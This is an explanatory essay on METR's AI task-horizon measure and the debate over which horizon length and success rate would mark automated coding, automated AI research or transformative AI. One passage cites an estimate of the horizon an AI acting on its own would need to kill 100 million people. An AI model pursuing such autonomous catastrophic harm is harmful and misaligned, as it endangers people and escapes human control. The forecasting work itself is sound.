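# Which task horizon and reliability level would mark transformative AI

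## What a task horizon measures and what hangs on the choice of threshold

A task horizon is the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps. An agent with a horizon of two hours at 50 percent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025 and publishes the main figures.

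The task horizons of the best models have grown exponentially for years. Forecasters therefore extend the trend to a chosen length, such as a month or a year, and treat the date it reaches that length as the date of a milestone. The most ambitious milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about which length to choose, how reliably an AI must succeed at tasks of that length, and what reaching that threshold would show.

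### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, using 170 tasks, most in programming and machine-learning research. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours, and seven are research-engineering problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, ideally thirtyfold, by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

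The team then timed professionals with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who made more than 800 attempts over a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (an average on a logarithmic scale, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating). The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no timed attempts. Outside the very short tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the method leaves out the failures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), took failed attempts into account and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent.

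Next, each AI attempts every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task yields a score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. The researchers then fit a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the task's length and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each AI, the fit finds *h*, the 50 percent horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

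The same curve yields a horizon at any other success level. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{horizon at } p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80 percent this comes to *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, and a fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86. An AI with that slope and a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would succeed on about 94 percent of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of 5.4-hour tasks, and 17 percent of tasks that take a work-month (167 hours). Success declines gradually as tasks get longer, so no single length separates what the AI can do from what it can't, and any quoted horizon depends on a choice of success level, even when that level isn't stated.

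Kwa and colleagues plot each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50 percent horizon of about two seconds, and its o3 model, from 2025, reached 110 minutes. Across that span, they found that the 50 percent horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizon doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days.

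They trust the slope more than any one model's horizon, because a suite with unusually easy tasks would raise every model's horizon without changing the slope. ErnestScribbler came to a similar view after carrying the uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

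METR has since had to replace its tasks as models became able to complete them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, models were close to the limit of what the new suite could measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but did not take the figure literally.

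In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had task horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in a news account of the same update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats the doubling time but gives the horizon as about a work week, following a report in The Information. Going from 27 hours to a 40-hour work week takes a little over half a doubling, or about two months at the current pace. The calculations below start from 27 hours.

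### What a horizon does not mean

A task horizon is the amount of human labor, done in sequence by one person, that an AI can replace with a 50 percent chance of success. People most often mistake it for the time an AI can work on its own, according to a January 2026 METR note by one of the 2025 paper's main authors. AIs that solve a task usually do so much faster than people, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in a fraction of that time. Running an agent for three days does not show that it has a three-day horizon.

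A company also can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than the AI's horizon. According to the same note, some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, particularly where mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work automated either. The AI may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to sort out.

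Horizons also vary widely by kind of work. The METR author reports that horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, while those for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. When people refer to "the" task horizon of a model, they nearly always mean its horizon on software and research tasks.

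A task horizon also depends on whose time is measured. The people METR timed were competent but new to the task. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real fixes to METR's own code, and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI performance matched the contractors' times. On those ratios, a work-month in METR's units would be roughly 9 to 33 hours for someone who maintains the code. The ratio may well shrink on longer projects, since a newcomer gets to know a codebase over a month, but the sample was too small and the fixes too short to tell.

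Horizons of months or years are ambiguous as well as subject to measurement error. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most human projects of that length involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace an employee who gets a manager's usual feedback on a three-year project, or that it can do the project with no feedback at all. According to the METR note, there is no right answer as to which, because none of the tasks involved any back-and-forth with a human. A forecaster who sets the threshold at a year or ten years therefore has to describe what such a task would look like before anyone can judge whether an AI has passed.

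### Transformative AI and the milestones short of it

Holden Karnofsky introduced "transformative AI" in 2016 as a working term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* defined it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky meant the term to be broader than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines used much the same test, requiring an impact on the world's course at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's.

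Muehlhauser (2019) conceded in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI included AI that outperforms humans in a wide array of jobs and AI that makes major contributions to science or engineering. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the fair objection that it is far from obvious how such advances would add up to change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

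This objection matters for choosing a threshold because Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, while METR measures performance on test tasks. Curve-fitting alone cannot connect the two, so a forecaster has to choose a milestone that links them. It should be an ability concrete enough to tie to a task horizon and important enough to stand in for the transformation, or at least to signal that it is close.

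The nearest such milestone is automated coding, in which AI takes over software engineering at a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used two versions of it, the "superhuman coder" and the "automated coder". Automated AI research is further off. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place the "superhuman AI researcher" at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. The automation of most work is furthest off, and is close to Karnofsky's example of AI that outperforms people in a wide range of jobs.

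Someone who cares about the whole economy might still set the threshold at coding or research, reasoning that AI able to do AI research would soon produce AI that does everything else. That choice depends on how quickly they expect this to happen. A forecaster who expects progress to stall on scarce computing power, slow experiments or work in the physical world will want to wait until AI can do the rest of the economy's work.

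So a usable threshold needs a task length, a success level and a target. Forecasts often leave one of them out. "One month" by itself could mean that AI succeeds at half of month-long programming tasks or at nearly all of them, and it could be meant to mark the end of coding as a human job or an economic revolution. Kwa and colleagues stated all three for their extrapolation. They used a length of one work-month, a success level of 50 percent and the modest target of AI capable of automating many software tasks that now take people a month. They did not call that transformative AI, so later readers who use the one-month horizon to date transformative AI have changed the target.

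The target also determines which horizon to look at. Horizons on software tasks are a reasonable guide to automated coding but a poor guide to the automation of most work, because horizons on screen-based tasks lag far behind them.

### What the choice changes

Because horizons grow by doubling, the time between two thresholds is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio multiplied by the doubling time. Going from 27 hours to a work-month of 167 hours is a factor of 6.2, or 2.6 doublings, which take between nine and ten months at the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling. Going from a work-month to a work-year of 2,000 hours takes another 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the current pace and 25 at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. Going from a work-month to ten work-years takes 6.9 doublings, or 25 months at the current pace.

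Raising the success level similarly moves a threshold further away. If the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 adds 2.3 doublings at any task length, or a little over eight months at the current pace. The table gives the distance from November 2026 to six thresholds under these assumptions.

| Threshold | Doublings still needed | Months, doubling every 3.6 | Months, doubling every 7 |
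|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month at 50 percent | 2.6 | 9 | 18 |
| One work-month at 80 percent | 5.0 | 18 | 35 |
| One work-year at 50 percent | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |
| One work-year at 80 percent | 8.5 | 31 | 60 |
| Ten work-years at 50 percent | 9.5 | 34 | 67 |
| Ten work-years at 80 percent | 11.9 | 43 | 83 |

These figures illustrate the effect of the choice of threshold. They are not forecasts, because they assume a steady trend far beyond the range in which METR has measured one. Two people who agree on every measurement and on the pace can still differ by almost three years about when AI will be transformative, if one sets the threshold at a work-month at 50 percent reliability and the other at ten work-years at 80 percent. At the older pace, they would differ by more than five years. The two thresholds are 9.2 doublings apart, compared with about 11.7 between GPT-2 and o3.

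Errors in the starting point matter less. If ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 applied in full, every entry in the 3.6-month column would move by about four months, and the gaps between the rows would stay the same. The 80 percent rows are less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis with a different statistical model, estimates that METR's 80 percent horizons are too high by roughly a factor of ten, because METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty and tasks of the same length vary a good deal in difficulty. A correction of that size would add 3.3 doublings, or 12 months, to each of those rows.

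The steady pace is the weakest assumption, and the doubling time has so far been getting shorter. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* records that the January 2026 revision of the suite cut METR's estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The latest estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Kwa and colleagues expected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031 at their original pace. If the horizon grows from 27 hours at the current pace, it would reach one month around September 2027.

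Continued acceleration would bring all the thresholds closer and shrink the gaps between them. Suppose each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. A horizon of one work-month at 50 percent reliability would then be about nine months away and one of ten work-years about 23, a gap of 14 months instead of the 25 implied by a constant doubling time. The horizon would become infinite after 36 months. According to the METR note, there is a good argument for something like this, even if it sounds like an artifact of the algebra, because a fully general AI would have no limit on the length of task it could complete. If each doubling instead took 10 percent longer than the last, the gap would widen to 43 months. The choice of task length therefore matters less to people who expect strong acceleration than to those who expect a slowdown.

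We can't yet tell from the measurements which of these pictures is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four shapes of growth that fit the existing data equally well but give different forecasts. With steady doubling, the 95 percent interval for reaching a horizon of 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033. With a curve that bends upward, it runs from July 2028 to March 2032. The METR author gives a starker example from the AI Futures Project's model, in which changing one parameter, for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes, can move the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

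Each doubling of the task horizon may not represent an equal increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. An AI could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Elsewhere the relation was close to a straight line, which supports treating doublings as equal steps over that range. But this is little evidence about the range from a work-month to ten work-years, where most of the disagreement over thresholds lies.

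## The case for one month

The one-month threshold is older than METR's measurements. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t* for each one. METR took the one-month threshold from this scale, and forecasters have since tied that threshold to the automation of coding and of AI research.

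### Ngo's scale

A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at answering questions about short passages, and a one-hour AGI at sitting exams, diagnosing patients and giving legal opinions. A one-day AGI would have to beat them at negotiating business deals and developing new apps. The tasks for a one-month AGI include founding a startup, supervising large projects, becoming proficient in a new field, writing a new operating system and making scientific discoveries. AI that did all this would fit Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI, which helps explain why readers settled on a month.

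But Ngo put the top of the scale at a year. A one-year AGI would have to beat people at "basically everything", because people can almost always split longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, into parts that don't require the full context. The case for one month applies the same argument to month-long parts.

Length mattered to Ngo because staying coherent over time is hard, even for people. Longer tasks also take a language model further from anything in its training data, and training on them requires more computing power and calendar time.

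One commenter on Ngo's post objected that the kind of work matters more than how long it takes. Summarizing a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) might both take a month, but the lidar designer has to build up concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than one would think without the scale. However, horizons already differ so much between kinds of work that an AI with a one-month horizon in software might have a horizon of only two to four hours in screen-based work.

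### METR's 167 hours

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the March 2025 version of METR's paper, Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for extrapolating to a month of 167 working hours. The first was that Ngo's list of tasks for that horizon includes large software applications, startups and discoveries. The second was that new hires finish onboarding and begin to produce value after about a month. An AI with a one-month horizon could therefore pick up context on the job as an employee does, then do tasks that depend on knowing the organization.

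The point about onboarding answers a real worry about short horizons, which is that an AI that can only manage a few hours of work is always a newcomer, like the contractors who were much slower than METR's own staff. An AI that can do a month's work has time to learn the context it lacks at first. But the source that Kwa and colleagues cite for onboarding gives a range from a few weeks to more than a year. METR also designs its tasks to need little context, so an AI could pass month-long versions without showing that it can learn how an organization works.

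Kwa and colleagues accepted a 50 percent success level on the intuition that a system able to do month-long tasks even half the time would be "transformative for our society" and might have abilities that could cause catastrophic harm. This claim goes well beyond the paper's headline forecast, and they don't argue for it further. They warn in a footnote that a one-month horizon on software tasks is not a one-month AGI in Ngo's much broader sense. They thought such a system might still be broadly capable, because AI abilities in different areas have tended to rise together.

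### Why longer tasks might need little more

Supporters of the one-month threshold think that an AI able to do a month's work has nearly all the abilities a longer project requires, partly because large projects can be divided into shorter tasks. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote in March 2025 that AIs able to do multi-week tasks could probably take on multi-year projects with a little oversight. He gave the example of a PhD thesis, which a student can break into pieces that take weeks or months.

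Cotra explained in early 2026 why this works for long projects but not short ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has distinct parts, but work on one keeps affecting the others. A month-long project may go better with a written design and a list of separate jobs, and a project of several years nearly always has milestones and a team. On this view, most long software projects consist of tasks that take a few weeks each.

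If that were strictly true, Cotra reasoned, AIs that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some of them managing the work and assigning pieces to the others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs a sense of the whole might itself be a two-month task. That project would then require a two-month horizon, and a larger one might take even longer to plan. The threshold therefore depends on how planning time grows with project size, and Cotra offers only this one guess.

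Dividing a project also helps only if someone can tell good pieces from bad ones. Suppose a year-long project splits into 12 month-long pieces, and an AI has an independent 50 percent chance of completing each. Without checking, it would get all 12 right about once in 4,096 tries. At 80 percent per piece, the chance rises to about 7 percent. If the AI can recognize its failures and retry each failed piece, it needs only 24 attempts at single pieces on average to finish the project, or 15 at the 80 percent rate. The argument is therefore much stronger for tasks where tests expose a failure at once than for work where a mistake may not surface for months.

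Length also matters less if an AI can correct itself. Greenblatt argued in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" is software engineering) that an AI general enough to keep noticing and repairing its own mistakes has no natural limit on how long a task it can complete. Todd asked what skill a multi-year task would need that an AI capable of multi-month tasks could lack. In the comments on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* (2025), Nikola Jurkovic, a co-author of the METR paper, gave a similar reason for expecting horizons to grow faster. Staying coherent for a month, a year and ten years seemed to Jurkovic to be nearly the same skill, so AIs would learn to do all of them in quick succession.

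Memory is one possible answer to Todd's question. A commenter on Jurkovic's post pointed out that people's memories keep working for a lifetime, perhaps by means that language models lack. Another commenter estimated that if a person reads or thinks roughly 40,000 tokens (word fragments) a day, that comes to 1.2 million tokens in a month and 44 million in three years. AI companies at the time offered models that could take in about one million tokens at once, so a month of experience would nearly fit, while three years would need 44 times as much room. That commenter expected better hardware to make such long inputs feasible but wasn't sure that models would learn from them as people learn from experience.

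### Jurkovic's estimate of 1.5 work-months

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) quantifies the threshold as part of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. It forecasts the arrival of the first "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does. The company must also be able to use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

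Jurkovic thought this would take a time horizon of about 1.5 work-months at 80 percent reliability on METR's tasks, and gave an 80 percent chance that the real requirement was between 16 and 4,000 hours. Lifland's median estimate in the same document was ten years.

Jurkovic briefly argued that AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once its horizon reached about 90 minutes, because the people METR timed had a horizon only that long by METR's own measure. Jurkovic also considered ten years a sensible upper bound on the length of task a superhuman coder would need to handle, and thought AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues.

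The 90-minute comparison is weak support for a low threshold. Kwa and colleagues encouraged people to give up on tasks that looked likely to take too long, and some gave up on tasks that seemed within their ability. A professional with a deadline and a salary would presumably have kept going longer. The point about one month is more persuasive, but it concerns AI that does large parts of the work with some help, while a superhuman coder has to do all the coding.

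The 1.5-month estimate is also less precise than it sounds. The median, about 253 hours, is just the midpoint of Jurkovic's range on a logarithmic scale. That range covers eight doublings, or 29 months of progress at the current pace, and includes both METR's work-month and a full work-year.

Jurkovic's threshold is much higher than METR's, although the two sound alike. The time horizon at 50 percent success is usually about five times the horizon at 80 percent, so Jurkovic's 253 hours at 80 percent corresponds to about 1,265 hours at 50 percent, or more than seven work-months. That is almost three doublings above METR's threshold, and those doublings would take ten or eleven months at the current pace.

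*Timelines Forecast* has a second forecasting method, in which completing month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability is only an early milestone. These tasks come with clear instructions and tests. The AI then has to learn to handle very large codebases, work without tests, juggle several projects, and specialize in the company's own work, and it has to become cheap and fast enough. Jurkovic's median estimates for the remaining steps, including one for unforeseen difficulties, add up to about 17 months of progress at the 2024 rate, six of them for cost and speed. On this method, even Jurkovic expected a considerable gap between completing month-long, checkable tasks and being a superhuman coder.

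### The measured horizon and the "true" one

In November 2025, Jurkovic's *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term* used a longer threshold, but for catastrophic risk. Jurkovic argued that an AI acting on its own would need a horizon of at least one work-year to kill 100 million people, because people would need at least a year of skilled labor to do the same.

A commenter replied that the relevant measure is a task's "irreducible time horizon", set by the longest part that can't be broken up, rather than the total amount of labor. AIs can write a billion words of fiction, which would take a person far more than a year, without having a horizon of that length. The commenter doubted that any task has an irreducible horizon of a year, and found it plausible that the first AIs with reliable one-month horizons would "basically not be time-horizon-limited in any way that humans aren't". Even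 a one-week horizon might be enough, though the commenter thought that unlikely.

Another reader asked whether this referred to horizons as METR measures them or to the "True Time Horizon". The commenter said they meant something more like the true one, but that the claim was also fairly plausible for well-scoped AI research tasks that a person could do remotely from start to finish. Neither defined "True Time Horizon", but it most naturally means the length of real work, with its vague goals and unwritten context, that an AI can complete. An AI could reach 167 hours on METR's curve while its true horizon was still much shorter. "Reliable" also suggests a success rate well above 50 percent, so the comment gives little support to METR's threshold of a month at 50 percent.

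A one-month horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was evidently not enough to automate AI research. In a 2026 post, Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 public models already had 50 percent horizons of between a month and several years on such tasks. The models write tests and keep using them to improve the program, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. On METR's suite, horizons were about 20 times shorter. AI companies still depended on human researchers, and Greenblatt gave a little under 30 percent odds that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028.

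Someone who favors the one-month threshold can reply that these weren't really month-long tasks. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested imagining an unlimited supply of people who each work on the project for only *T* hours, and defining the task's length as the smallest *T* at which they could still finish it. For rebuilding an existing program, *T* might be only a few days, because a newcomer can pick a failing test, fix the code and hand over to the next person. Greenblatt agreed that horizons on these tasks might be a few days by this definition, but added that an AI with a horizon of about a week in this sense might already speed up AI research a lot, provided the total labor stayed within about 100 times what the task would normally take.

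The exchange suggests a problem with the case for one month. If long projects split easily into short pieces, an AI can finish a month-long test task without staying coherent for a month, so its score isn't evidence of the learning and self-correction that made a month seem sufficient. If they don't, a month may be too short for the longer projects. The argument works best if projects divide into pieces of about a month but no smaller, and if the test tasks can't be divided. Cotra's examples make the first condition plausible for some software projects, but Greenblatt's suggest that the test tasks can often be divided.

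### How the view has moved

By August 2025, Jurkovic was using one month mainly as a limit on forecasting. Jurkovic's *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* described a work-month as something like a new hire's first project, or what a researcher who had just switched teams could do in a month. It advised against extending the trend much past one month, because AI would by then be automating significant parts of AI research and growth in computing power might slow around 2030. The trend line could stop being useful at one month even if AI still had a long way to go.

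In the same post, Jurkovic's median date for automating AI research was the end of 2028. A commenter noticed that this seemed to put full automation at about the time AI reached 80 percent success on month-long checkable tasks, and asked whether that wasn't surprisingly fast. Jurkovic replied that even a one-year horizon at 50 percent was "very likely not enough to automate AI research". The 2028 date relied on partial automation speeding up progress and on the possibility of new breakthroughs. Jurkovic's best guess was that by then horizons would reach about ten years at 50 percent and three years at 80 percent.

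A one-year horizon at 50 percent corresponds to roughly 400 hours at 80 percent, which is longer than the 253 hours Jurkovic thought in April would be enough for a superhuman coder. Both statements can be true because research involves more than coding, but together they make one month at most a threshold for automated coding. Jurkovic also wrote that, beyond about 2027, the share of AI research that is automated mattered more than the horizon, partly because it was unclear what a task of several years should look like.

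Others have claimed less for a one-month horizon. In 2025, Greenblatt expected AI research to start speeding up substantially at around that length, a change far short of full automation. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* objects to treating METR's one-month forecast as a date for AGI, because AGI should be able to do any intellectual task a person can. It suggests inventing important new ideas as a harder test.

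In late 2026, Jurkovic estimated a more than 50 percent chance that AI companies would start a self-improvement loop within three years, with AI doing the research that produces better AI. Jurkovic expected several companies to have AI that could do the work of their researchers and engineers by then, and did not tie the forecast to a particular task horizon.

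## The case for a year or more at 80 percent success

Forecasters who favor a threshold of a year or more start from the difference between METR's test tasks and an engineer's real work. The tests come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR timed on them were new to the code. To replace the engineers at an AI company, an AI will therefore need a much longer horizon on the tests than it needs on the job. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project have done the most to estimate the required test horizon, and their medians, all at 80 percent success, have ranged from one work-year to about 125 work-years.

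### Superhuman coders and automated coders

The forecast Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025 was for the superhuman coder, which has to outnumber a company's engineers thirty to one and work thirty times as fast as the best of them. A company with 200 research engineers, for example, would have to be able to run 6,000 agents on 5 percent of its computing budget, and an agent would have to finish a job that takes the company's best engineer six weeks in one working day on average. The tasks include implementing experiments in any researcher's specialty, but not thinking up experiments or deciding which to run. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 5 percent because they expected AI companies to be spending about that share on automated research by then.

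This milestone requires low running costs and speed as well as skill. Together, the 6,000 agents would do 900 times the work of the 200 engineers, even if all 200 were as good as the company's best. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress released that December, made an easier milestone, the automated coder, its main one. An automated coder also runs on 5 percent of the company's computing power, but it only has to match the existing coding staff working without AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) restates the test as whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

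Engineers could still be useful after that point, because the test compares AI alone with people alone. An AI can pass while remaining worse than people at parts of the job if it does well enough at other parts to compensate. Lifland estimated that meeting the thirtyfold requirements would take only four months under one forecasting method and about seven under another.

### Why coding stands in for the rest

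Neither milestone is transformative AI. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the group cares about coding because it leads to automated AI research, after which AI might improve very quickly. Forecasters can also extrapolate coding progress from METR's trend, but they have nothing similar for most other abilities.

According to this argument, AI that does all the coding lets a company run experiments faster. Faster research produces AI with better "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Once AI's taste matches that of the best human researchers, the company can automate research altogether, and the AI researchers then build systems that outperform people at nearly everything else. Lifland illustrated the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher with figures recalled from the AI 2027 forecast. People working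 alone might need three years for this step, but it would take about seven months if the superhuman coder made research five times as fast.

Computing power limits how much coding alone can speed up research. Lifland recalled that, in the group's later model, unlimited coding labor would speed up research only about fifteenfold if the company had no more computing power for experiments and no better taste in choosing them. Most of any explosive growth would therefore have to come from better research taste, and the AI Futures Project found it uncertain whether taste would improve fast enough. With Lifland's median settings, improvements in taste alone would not cause runaway progress, because each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of simulations, however, each doubling took less time than the last.

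Lifland and Kokotajlo also consider factors outside the model, such as the automation of chip production. According to a summary of their views in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland's median estimate of the time from an automated coder to superintelligence is two years, and Kokotajlo's is 18 months. Readers who find the feedback loop less plausible can still use these estimates of the required horizon, but only as thresholds for automated coding.

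### From six months on the job to ten years on the tests

Lifland first estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work, measured by how long tasks take the best engineers when they have strong incentives. Lifland thought an AI that could fairly consistently do tasks of that length could probably automate large coding projects, while one limited to tasks of less than a week almost certainly couldn't. The 80 percent range for this estimate ran from one week to 12 years, or 40 to 24,000 hours of work.

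Lifland then converted this into a horizon on a hypothetical version of METR's tests with much longer tasks, assuming METR still chose and timed people as it does now. The median rose twentyfold, to ten work-years, and the range widened to between one month and 1,200 years.

Two considerations raised the number. First, METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of real work, and Lifland guessed that the most important of these was poor feedback. Second, the people METR times are fairly competent but not the best, aren't always experts in the task, and don't know the code. They take longer than experts who know the code would, which inflates the AI's horizon. A third consideration lowered the number, because some of METR's scoring is unrealistically unforgiving and the tests may therefore be harder than the job in some respects.

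Lifland did not break the factor of 20 into parts, but the part due to unfamiliarity with the code can be checked roughly. In METR's small comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Lifland expected familiarity to matter less on long projects, since a newcomer has time to learn the code. If so, most of the factor of 20 has to come from difficulties that METR's tasks leave out, for which Lifland had only rough guesses. If the contractors' ratio instead held for long projects, unfamiliarity would account for most of the 20 and leave a factor of only 1.1 to 4 for everything else.

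The markup also explains much of the gap between Lifland's estimate and Jurkovic's 1.5 work-months, which included no such conversion. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 16 months at the current pace. Lifland's real-work figure of six months is two doublings above Jurkovic's.

Lifland's horizon is also stricter than METR's in that it counts an AI's success only if the AI finishes the task at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. This requirement made no difference to METR's results at the time, because the AIs were already cheaper than people. It could matter later if companies get long tasks done by spending far more on AIs than human engineers would cost.

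Lifland conceded that 1,200 years sounds high but thought the gap between the tests and real work might be very large. The range describes a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), so its two ends determine the rest. A quarter of the probability falls below about ten work-months and another quarter above about 124 work-years. Lifland's median is ten years, but the distribution also gives a better than one-in-four chance that a single year is enough.

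### One month plus a series of gaps

Lifland gave significantly more weight to the forecast's second method, in which month-long tasks are only an early milestone. This method separately estimates how long AI will take to overcome each difficulty the tests leave out, instead of accounting for them all with one long horizon.

The method starts from an AI that matches the best human performance on METR's eight-hour research-engineering problems. The AI must then learn to complete month-long software projects that come with tests and involve changing up to 10,000 lines of code. "Month-long" is a loose description, since the simulation used a range of 8 to 1,000 hours with a midpoint of about 90.

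Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the forecasters could add up the times between them. They expected an AI that had reached every milestone to have a horizon of about six months. That is the length Lifland thought real work required, so his figure doesn't conflict with the one-month figure here, which marks the point at which the AI can do long tasks under favorable conditions.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates with the same method. The table gives each side's median for every step, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

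| What the AI must learn to do | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Complete month-long projects with tests, at 80 percent | 18 | 12.7 |
| Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests, from a vague description | 6 | 18.3 |
| Handle several interacting projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Specialize in an AI company's own projects | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Reach the required cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
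| Overcome unforeseen difficulties | 5.5 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch expected AI to reach month-long projects sooner than Lifland did, but expected the remaining steps to take longer. Lifland's medians for those steps add up to 24.5 months and FutureSearch's to 61.9. Missing feedback accounts for a third of the difference, more than any other step. These sums are only a rough guide, because the median total of several skewed estimates tends to be higher than the sum of their medians.

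Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch called missing feedback the biggest disagreement between the two sides. He put the difference at 14 months, comparing FutureSearch's 18.3 months with 4.5 months, the average of Lifland's 6 and Jurkovic's 3. Schwarz argued that if a software task takes a person six months, researchers may need about that long to produce good examples of it or to check an AI's attempts. That would make it hard to see how they could develop an AI for such tasks in much less time.

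FutureSearch's forecasters also pointed to how AIs earned their scores on METR's research-engineering problems. The agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. Much of the agents' success came from making small adjustments to a starting solution, which works poorly when no score is available. On real projects, the agents would also have to keep track of what dozens of colleagues want, even as it changes and without a complete written record.

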